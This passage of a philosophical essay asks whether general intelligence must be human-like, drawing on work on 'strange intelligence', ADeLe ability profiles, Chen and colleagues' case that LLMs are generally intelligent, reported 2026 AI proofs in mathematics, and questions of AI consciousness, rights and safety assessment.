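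To turn such a system into strict AGI, developers would have to remove its deficits and also make it worse at what it does best. Schneider sees no reason why they would weaken it just to satisfy a definition. She concludes that AI could become superintelligent without ever being strict AGI, and that people who wait for a human-like machine as a warning might overlook the AI that already exists.

A defender of the linear model could reply that a system might pass the human level overall without having a human pattern of abilities, just as a climber has to pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit, whichever path she takes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. Passing the human level makes sense for a single task, but machines reached it in arithmetic long before chess, and in chess long before Go. A system could eventually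 surpass us at everything without ever having been our equal overall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the idea of a "savant", which has encouraged stereotypes about them. They instead distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which is like ours, from *strange intelligence*, which is not. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is outwardly familiar but inwardly strange, because it gets the usual answers by an unusual method. Both kinds of familiarity come in degrees and depend on who "we" are. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to most people than an octopus's, and a neighbour's is more familiar than that of someone from a very different society.

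"Strange" is therefore not a low mark. It describes a relation between a system and the people judging it, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel chose the word partly because it makes the human point of view obvious. They draw two consequences for testing:

- A bizarre failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, does not show that a system lacks high general intelligence.
- An excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not show that a system has broad abilities.

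People make mistakes that would look absurd to a creature that didn't share them. In many optical illusions, we go on seeing two equal lines as unequal even after measuring them, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Yet if intelligence were a single quantity, one absurd mistake could decide a system's rank, and a system that confused a strawberry with a toy poodle would have to rank below any child who could tell them apart.

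Still, each further failure of a different kind makes it less plausible that a system's abilities are broad. The warning about success also needs some qualification, because language models' scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. A high score in algebra is therefore some evidence of ability in geometry, but much weaker evidence of the ability to follow a rope through a drawing, because few of those tests resemble that task.

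### A ranking that depends on the weights

To rank strange systems on one scale, we would have to decide how much each type of task matters and combine each system's results into one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such number would be arbitrary, because another, equally plausible calculation would give a very different one.

We can see the problem with two systems and four types of task. The scores out of 10 are invented:

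| | Proofs | Programming | Picture puzzles | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-prover | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Assistant | 5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

If every type counts equally, the theorem-prover averages 6.0 and the assistant 6.5. A mathematician might give proofs 40% of the weight, programming 30%, picture puzzles 10% and planning 20%. The averages are then:

Theorem-prover: 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.4

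A: 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.8

Now the theorem-prover ranks higher. Someone who thinks a general intelligence should have no serious weakness might instead compare the systems' lowest scores, 2 for the theorem-prover and 5 for the assistant, and rank the assistant higher again.

A newer assistant might score 6, 5, 9 and 8, which is better than the old one at proofs and planning and equal at the rest. Its average would be at least as high whatever weights we chose, and higher if proofs or planning had any weight. We can therefore call the newer assistant the better system without agreeing on the weights.

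Two systems can be ranked in an order that holds under all weightings only when one is at least as good as the other at everything. The newer assistant is better than the theorem-prover at picture puzzles but worse at proofs, so it ranks higher if we put nearly all the weight on picture puzzles and lower if we put nearly all of it on proofs. The order of any two systems that are each better at something depends on the weights in the same way.

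How common are such pairs? If scores on different types of task were unrelated, a system would have a one in 16 chance of beating another on all four, so one pair in eight would have an order. Correlated scores make an order more likely. The table assumes that scores follow bell curves and that every two types of task have the same correlation:

| Correlation between types of task | Pairs with an order, 4 types | Pairs with an order, 18 types |
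|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 11% |
| 0.73 | about 57% | about 29% |

A correlation of 0.5 is about typical of human mental tests, and 0.73 is the average that Ilić and Gignac found among language models. Most pairs of systems can be ranked when there are only four types of task and the correlation is 0.73, but with 18 types, most pairs can't be ranked at either correlation. The more finely we divide intelligence, the less often we can rank two systems without first deciding which abilities matter most.

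### Profiles in place of ranks

Instead of combining the scores, we could report them separately. A plain list of test results has a weakness, though, because a score depends on how hard the questions were as well as on the system. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to separate the two by rating the questions first. Their team includes José Hernández-Orallo, who had earlier helped to design a test for any human, animal or machine. The method, called ADeLe, works like this:

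1. Researchers write instructions for rating how much a question demands on each of 18 scales, from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person.
2. An LLM uses the instructions to rate the questions. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people who had rated a sample.
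3. The system under test answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers look only at questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot how the success rate falls as the demand rises.
4. The system's ability on that scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Its 18 abilities make up its *ability profile*.

For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may require level 4 on understanding other minds and level 0 on reasoning about quantities. The scale for time measures a different source of difficulty. Ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder than one sum because there are more chances to make a mistake, but they require no more mathematical ability.

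Llama-3.1-405B, a large openly available LLM, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Its ability also wouldn't change if a better model appeared, because an ability isn't a rank among people or models.

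Profiles can explain results that otherwise seem contradictory. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that solved 90.5% of the problems in one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% in another. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical problems in the easier test required levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while those in the harder test required about 4 and sometimes 5. Whether this model "can reason" therefore depends on how difficult the problems are.

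The profiles also show that some real pairs of systems have no overall order. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 LLMs and found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, whereas models trained to reason step by step did better on logic and quantities, even when they were small. A large older model can therefore have more knowledge than a small reasoning model but do worse on logic and quantities.

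A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. To predict results more accurately, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on each model's past results, using the demand ratings and how easily someone could guess the answer. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. An LLM they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.69 on new benchmarks.

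Microsoft's announcement of the research, *ADeLe*, gives the accuracy of predictions on new tasks as about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This seems to be a misreading of the two models' AUROCs, 0.88 and 0.87, which are for familiar tasks and are not percentages of correct predictions. The difference matters because GPT-4o answered 71% of all the questions correctly, so anyone who always predicted success would have been right 71% of the time, with an AUROC of only 0.5.

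LLMs tended to fail more often as the demands rose, even though people wrote the scales and based them partly on human psychology. Their failures are evidently less random than a collection of their oddest mistakes would suggest. However, the battery contains only text and has few questions at the highest level, and the results so far are mainly for models that are now old.

The ratings also help with shifting standards, because researchers can discover that a test is poor before any machine passes it. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were said to measure with the abilities their questions required. In the best benchmark, only 40% of the abilities on either list were on both, and in nine there was no overlap. This is a strict standard, since a benchmark can fail it just by having questions of similar difficulty. But a civil service exam that is supposed to test logic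 and also requires a lot of knowledge is a poor test of logic, whether a person or a machine passes it.

Using 18 scales still leaves a weighting problem within scales, since one such as "logical reasoning" covers many kinds of task. Other researchers would also divide up abilities differently, but we can compare the divisions by how well they predict results on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues tried smaller sets of scales and two other classifications, and report that none predicted nearly as well as their own. The ADeLe Team nonetheless says that the initial choice of classification is not very important, provided that researchers then find out which scales help to predict a given model's results. Such evidence can support or undermine a list of abilities, but it can't determine how much proofs matter compared with planning.

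### Is a person more intelligent than a calculator?

The philosopher Tim Crane thinks the search for a scale rests on a mistake about the word "intelligence". In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that intelligence is an *evaluative* concept, like morality or rationality. We use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts, and people can also think unintelligently. He therefore denies that intelligence has a hidden nature for scientists to discover and engineers to copy, though he accepts that there are facts about what human minds can do.

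Crane points out that we also call people intelligent for their insight into others, even if they are bad at mathematics, and that such judgements depend heavily on context. He thinks reserving the word for what IQ tests measure is merely a stipulation. Some early testers admitted this. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Crane concludes that no single scale could rank people, machines and animals, with a famous philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom, and adds that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

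Almost everyone would readily say that a philosopher is more intelligent than a bacterium, or that a person is more intelligent than a pocket calculator. An evaluative concept can still allow such comparisons. For example, teachers judge essays by originality, clarity and use of evidence, and they can tell an excellent essay from a terrible one without an agreed formula for combining these criteria.

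The calculator is better than a person at arithmetic, so neither ranks higher under *all* weightings. But suppose the calculator scores 10 for arithmetic and 0 for everything else, while a person scores 3 for arithmetic and 7 for everything else. The calculator ranks higher only if arithmetic gets more than half the total weight, and nobody who wanted to measure general intelligence would choose such weights. We can compare two systems if every *reasonable* weighting puts them in the same order, even if we can't say exactly which weightings are reasonable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

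The case of the theorem-prover and the assistant is different, because equal weights and the mathematician's weights are both reasonable but rank the two systems in opposite orders. For such pairs, Crane is right that there is no further fact about which is more intelligent, and the useful question is which is better for a particular job.

His rejection of superintelligence goes too far. Good defines it as a machine that far surpasses any person at *all* intellectual activities. This definition doesn't require a single scale, because a system that beats us at everything ranks above us however we weight the activities. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion doesn't require one either, because it depends only on a machine that keeps getting better at designing machines, which is one ability among many. A single scale is necessary for claims about amounts, such as that one system is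 twice as intelligent as another or that AI's intelligence doubles every year. Nobody can check such a claim until the person making it says which abilities count and by how much.

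## Which verdicts about AI change if human-likeness is not required?

If we stop requiring intelligent systems to resemble humans, the verdict on LLMs is the most likely to change, since a pocket calculator would still lack general intelligence and an adult human would still have it. In their *Nature* comment of February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that the verdict on LLMs should change because, by reasonable standards, LLMs already have general intelligence.

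### Four requirements to drop

Chen and colleagues begin by rejecting four requirements, which Johnson summarises:

- General intelligence need not be perfect, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own subject.
- It need not cover every task, since nobody can do everything. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.
- It need not be human-like, since the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.
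- It need not amount to superintelligence.

Only the point about human-likeness removes humans as a standard. The other points still use that standard, in the machines' favour, because they excuse machines from demands that people can't meet either. On Legg and Hutter's scale of universal intelligence, by contrast, a weakness lowers a system's score whether or not people share it.

In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. We can judge how much is enough from clear cases such as people, who qualify, and calculators, which don't, though any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Edward Feser objects on his blog that the definition is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence. Listing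 areas avoids the circularity, but someone then has to justify including mathematics and leaving out the ability to find a way through a crowded room.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. A system at the *Turing-test level* has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. A system at the *expert level* performs like a gold medallist at international olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. A system at the *superhuman level* makes revolutionary discoveries and consistently outperforms leading experts. In February they judged that the best LLMs had reached the first two levels. They did not require the third, because hardly any person would reach it.

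They then infer that general intelligence best explains all this evidence. Daily Nous quotes them comparing this to how we judge other people without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but successes add to the evidence.

How much evidence of general intelligence a system provides by passing several tests depends on how different the tests are. Suppose a generally intelligent system is five times as likely to pass an exam as a system that relies on some trick. If a system passes three exams and each would need a different trick, the odds that it is generally intelligent rise by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. But if one trick, such as memorising old exam papers, works for all three, the second and third passes add almost nothing and the factor stays close to 5. One trick might work for exams in law, medicine and history, but it is much less likely to work for a conversation,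 a new proof and an unfamiliar game.

Chen and colleagues add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but we also know much more about people before we test them, which is the point of Tim Maudlin's argument about origins. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks the comparison also unfairly favours machines because no person has an LLM's memory, data and energy supply. The commenter says we should compare the LLM with a human who had the same resources, and likens the current comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight.

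This is a good objection to the claim that LLMs are efficient, but not to the claim that they are intelligent. We don't judge a student less intelligent because she is well fed and has a good memory. Similarly, a projectile's real shortcoming is that it can't steer, not that it uses too much gunpowder.

### Which objections are really human-centred?

Chen and colleagues also answer a long list of objections and attribute some of the resistance to anthropocentric bias. We can check each objection for this bias by asking whether someone could explain why its requirement matters without mentioning humans.

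They call the requirement of a body a bias "wielded only against AI". They argue that people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Daniel Story objects that their own definition already takes its tasks from humans, and this makes the charge of bias look odd. In the same Daily Nous discussion, Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. This reason for requiring a body has nothing to do with humans, and many people who accept it are happy to call molluscs intelligent. Conner adds that Hawking was an embodied person who acted in the world, unlike a brain in a vat, and that the radio alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

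However, a system may be able to get feedback without a body. An AI agent adapts to feedback when it runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its mistake, or when it discovers the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game by trying the controls. Anyone who thinks this is not enough has to explain what physical feedback would add. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds converging evidence that human concepts are grounded in sensing and moving, but concludes that this evidence does not show that general intelligence requires a body. To infer that it does, we would have to make the human-centred assumption that every intelligent being forms concepts as humans do.

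The objection about agency is similar. Chen and colleagues grant that LLMs don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner replies that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly. This requirement isn't human-centred, because an animal could meet it.

But "forming goals" can mean choosing subgoals that serve a goal someone else supplied, or choosing one's own *final* goals. An agent told to fix a bug does the first when it decides to write a test and then look for the last change that broke the code. An employee who does the same on her manager's instructions is using her intelligence, so choosing one's own final goals seems to be a matter of independence rather than intelligence. Current agents can choose subgoals to some extent, and Conner's reason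 supports only this sense of "forming goals".

The reply about learning is weaker. Critics say that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good at chess as one who took a year. But if both took up Go, we would expect the fast learner to be ahead after a month, and this difference is what François Chollet means by intelligence. The requirement to learn quickly is not human-centred. Whether it is part of intelligence depends on whether we care about what a system can do now or how well it will cope with something new.

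LLMs also state falsehoods confidently, which people call hallucinating. The comment replies that humans have false memories and cognitive biases too. Elisa Freschi objects in the Daily Nous discussion that machines make completely different mistakes from ours. On its own, that objection is human-centred, since a mistake isn't worse for being unfamiliar. Another commenter there gives a better reason. A philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers may be wrong, but the commenter thinks an LLM's errors are unpredictable. We could test this on any system by asking how confident it is in each answer. About 90% of the answers it rates at 90% confidence should be right.

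Some critics say that LLMs have no model of the world. For Chen and colleagues, having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, for example whether a cup would have broken if it had fallen on a pillow. Ali Hasan points out that this view conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, because the man in the room could answer such questions without understanding them. Chen and colleagues don't discuss that argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a middle position, held by Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who attribute *instrumental knowledge* to LLMs, meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not the grounded understanding that people have. Instrumental knowledge can be enough for someone who needs correct predictions about cups, and anyone who denies that it is intelligence needs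 a reason other than its difference from human knowledge.

The complaint that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" isn't human-centred. The objection is that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail at truly new problems. Events can refute this prediction. In the Leiter Reports discussion in February, one commenter wrote that there was no evidence that LLMs could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any.

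### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

This doubt had some basis at the time. Another commenter on Leiter Reports quoted researchers who had used AI to answer open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers warned against overexcitement, because the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions.

By the end of November, AI had solved problems that no expert had been able to solve. In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. In October, OpenAI released 377 more results. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude.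 *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture three days later, and that OpenAI released its own the same day.

Valiant's conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the grid has *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus changed to a plus. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large grid, but the new proofs show that there are none for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Since the late 1970s, computer scientists had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem, the central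 question of their field.

The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) explains that the checkers had to establish whether the formal statement matched the original hypothesis, whether the code compiled and proved that statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean. They certified the proof within a day. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that several different checking programs gave the same result.

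Claude could not have copied this proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training data, because no proof existed before. Claude did recombine known ideas in a loose sense, since its argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work. A "stochastic parrot" that can recombine known ideas into a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can solve new problems. The title of Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a joke about this.

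Who deserves the credit is less clear. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided Claude for months. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he concludes that AGI has not arrived, because it would have made the human's help unnecessary. Alpöge himself, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

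Marcus is right that the proof was a joint achievement, but he holds machines to a higher standard than people. Mathematicians tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis without help and failed, and nobody thinks this shows they lacked general intelligence. Guidance also can't explain all of the year's results, since most of the 377 that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A better reason for caution is that even a very difficult proof is evidence of depth in mathematics but little evidence of breadth.

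AI has made revolutionary discoveries, at least in mathematics, but it has not clearly reached the superhuman level, because even there it does not consistently outperform leading experts. When Alpöge tried to produce a written version of the proof, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's (2026) *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Good mathematicians explain their ideas far better. Outside mathematics, the weaknesses are more basic. The leading models that Zhang and colleagues tested in July did far worse than people on simple picture puzzles, and the models of 2026 have also had trouble visualising three-dimensional shapes.

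Chen and colleagues never required the superhuman level, so for them these weaknesses matter only if they leave too little breadth. A critic who thinks general intelligence must include ordinary seeing can accept every proof of 2026 and still disagree with them. The new evidence has greatly strengthened the case for depth, but the two sides still have to decide how much breadth is enough.

### Does a proof have to make sense to us?

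The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would not give the Riemann result full credit even as mathematics. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs have traditionally been things that mathematicians can grasp, share and learn from, and that anyone with the right training could in principle check a proof without trusting anybody else. They think mathematicians should reconsider whether a formal proof that only a computer can check is the ideal.

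This standard is openly human-centred, and for some purposes it is justified. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, partly because the reasons help them prove other things. McBurnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, whose questions guided the checking, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But someone who only needs to know *that* it is true can rely on the Lean code. The standard also doesn't measure the prover's intelligence. If aliens sent us a correct proof that no human could follow, we might find it disappointing as mathematics, but we would hardly conclude that the aliens lacked intelligence.

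Experts can also come to understand an AI proof that is unreadable at first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October human experts unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". If human understanding made a proof an achievement, the AI's achievement would have grown while the experts were reading the proof, although the AI did nothing more.

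### Six systems under four concepts

We can see which verdicts depend on human-likeness by applying four concepts of intelligence to the same six systems. The folk concept is what ordinary speakers mean by "intelligence", the human test battery is Hendrycks and colleagues', goal achievement is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, and learning efficiency is Chollet's measure. Most of the verdicts are estimates based on the definitions, because nobody has tested all six systems in these ways.

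| | Folk concept | Human test battery | Goal achievement across environments | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Not intelligent | Hardly any marks | Almost none | None |
| Block's lookup table | Intelligent, until people learn how it works | High marks on written tests | Low, unless the table covers many environments | None |
| Chess engine like Deep Blue | Clever only at chess | Hardly any marks | Very low | None |
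| Chimpanzee | Intelligent, but less so than people | Can't take most of the tests | Probably well above the chess engine | Probably good |
| Adult human | Intelligent | High marks | High, but perhaps not far above simple learning programs | Good |
| AI agent of late 2026 | Disputed | High marks in some areas, low in others | Probably high, but nobody has measured it | Depends on whether training counts |

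The calculator and the chess engine do badly in every column. Neither counts as generally intelligent under any of the concepts, so we can't attribute that verdict to the human-centred ones.

The verdict on Ned Block's table changes more than any other. People who only chatted with it would think it intelligent, and most would change their minds on learning that it looks up its replies. On the test battery, it would do well on written questions. It could repeat what someone had told it 40 minutes earlier, because it chooses each reply by looking up the whole conversation so far. But it could not deal with pictures or sounds, and it would remember nothing after the hour ended. It would score poorly on achieving goals, because typed conversation is only one kind of environment. A larger table that covered many kinds would score highly on this but still get zero on Chollet's measure. Dropping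 human-likeness therefore doesn't settle the dispute about the table, because two concepts that don't require human mechanisms can lead to different verdicts on it.

The test battery is the only measure on which the chimpanzee does badly. A chimpanzee can't answer questions about American history or punctuation, so it scores very low, but it finds food, uses tools and learns from a few attempts. It also seems to have much of the basic knowledge of objects and numbers that Chollet allows for. It scores low on the battery mostly because the tasks chosen were human ones.

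Adult humans do well in every column, but they have no special position under goal achievement, where they may not score far above a simple program that learns. A human-centred concept therefore sometimes gives humans more credit than they would otherwise get.

Under the folk concept, the verdict on the AI agent depends on who is judging. Someone who looks for good conversation and knowledge will readily call it intelligent, but someone who thinks only living things can be intelligent never will. On the test battery, newer models probably score higher than GPT-5 did, but an agent that keeps written notes would still lose marks for not remembering as humans do. Under goal achievement, it would lose nothing for this if the notes worked. On learning efficiency, GPT-6 Astra does very well if we count only what happens during an ARC-AGI-3 game, but we don't know how well it does if we also count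 its training.

In the table, human standards disadvantage the chimpanzee much more than they disadvantage AI, although people often say that they disadvantage AI. LLMs learn from human writing, and many of our tests are written, so the human test battery suits them better than it suits any animal.

### From intelligence to consciousness

If a system can be intelligent without being like us, its intelligence is weaker evidence that it has experiences. Bertrand Russell explained that we believe other people have minds because they act as we do, and we know that our own thoughts and feelings cause our actions, so we infer that similar ones cause theirs. This inference depends on similar behaviour having similar causes. Machines can behave like us for different reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gets the same sums right as a schoolchild by a method that no schoolchild uses.

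In *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022) define computational intelligence by the share of computational problems that a system can solve. They argue that it is independent of consciousness, so learning how intelligent something is should not change how likely we think it is to have experiences. One of their arguments is that some people with disabilities are plainly conscious but can't solve problems that machines solve easily. If rights depended on solving problems, a machine might have a stronger claim to them than such a person, which Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras rightly find unacceptable.

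Their examples show that intelligence and consciousness can each exist without the other, but not that the two are statistically independent. Suppose that 60 of 100 beings are intelligent, and that 50 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40 are conscious. A being picked at random has a 60% chance of being conscious, while an intelligent one has an 83% chance (50 out of 60). So intelligence could be evidence of consciousness even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

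Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras also claim that machines are almost certainly not conscious. The independence of intelligence and consciousness can't support this claim, since it would make high intelligence evidence neither for nor against consciousness. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, wouldn't help us decide whether it has experiences, and so whether it may have interests of its own. We need other evidence for that, such as whether anything in the machine works the way pain does in animals.

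It doesn't follow that only human-like machines could matter morally. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, argues that future AI persons might deserve the same rights as humans while living in ways that violate our ordinary moral assumptions. He discusses two kinds of "monster":

- A *utility monster* gets great benefit from harming others. If we should maximise the total amount of well-being, and the monster gains more than its victims lose, we should apparently let it harm them.
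- A *fission-fusion monster* can divide into many individuals and merge again whenever it likes. This is a problem for theories based on individual rights, because they assume that we can count individuals.

An AI person might divide into a thousand copies the day before an election and merge again the day after. If each copy is a person with equal rights, each should have a vote. If they share one vote, 999 of them lose a right that every other person has.

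A commenter on Leiter Reports raises a related doubt about current LLMs. When we ask whether "it" is intelligent, we could mean GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or all the electrical activity in the data centre. The commenter thinks that companies have encouraged us to see separate beings where there are none, and that without a separate being there is nothing that could be intelligent. That conclusion is too strong, because we can judge an ability without counting individuals. An engineer can test whether a model adds correctly without deciding how many of it there are. But we can't assign rights without identifying individuals, because we have to know who holds them.

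### What misjudged ability means for safety

Safety assessors have to estimate what a system can do before people rely on it or misuse it. If they expect a human pattern of abilities, they can both underestimate and overestimate the same system. They may see an AI agent fail at a child's puzzle and conclude that it can't find serious flaws in a bank's software. They may also see it pass a medical exam and assume that, like most doctors, it will notice when a case is beyond it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the work of Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who call current AI systems *decoys* because researchers can mistake success at particular tasks for human-like thought. Inferring a doctor's judgement from the exam result is an example of this mistake.

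Assessors can also underestimate a system by putting too little effort into testing it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, about three months before the proof, a member of staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, though it made progress on a related problem. An assessor who had then recorded that Claude could not prove the hypothesis would have been right about that attempt but wrong about what Claude, or its successor, could soon do with months of expert guidance.

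Alpöge's guidance matters when deciding how much credit Claude deserves, but it should not reassure anyone assessing danger, because a person who wanted to misuse an AI system could also be an expert. Assessors therefore need to find out what the system can do with a skilled and patient user as well as what it can do alone.
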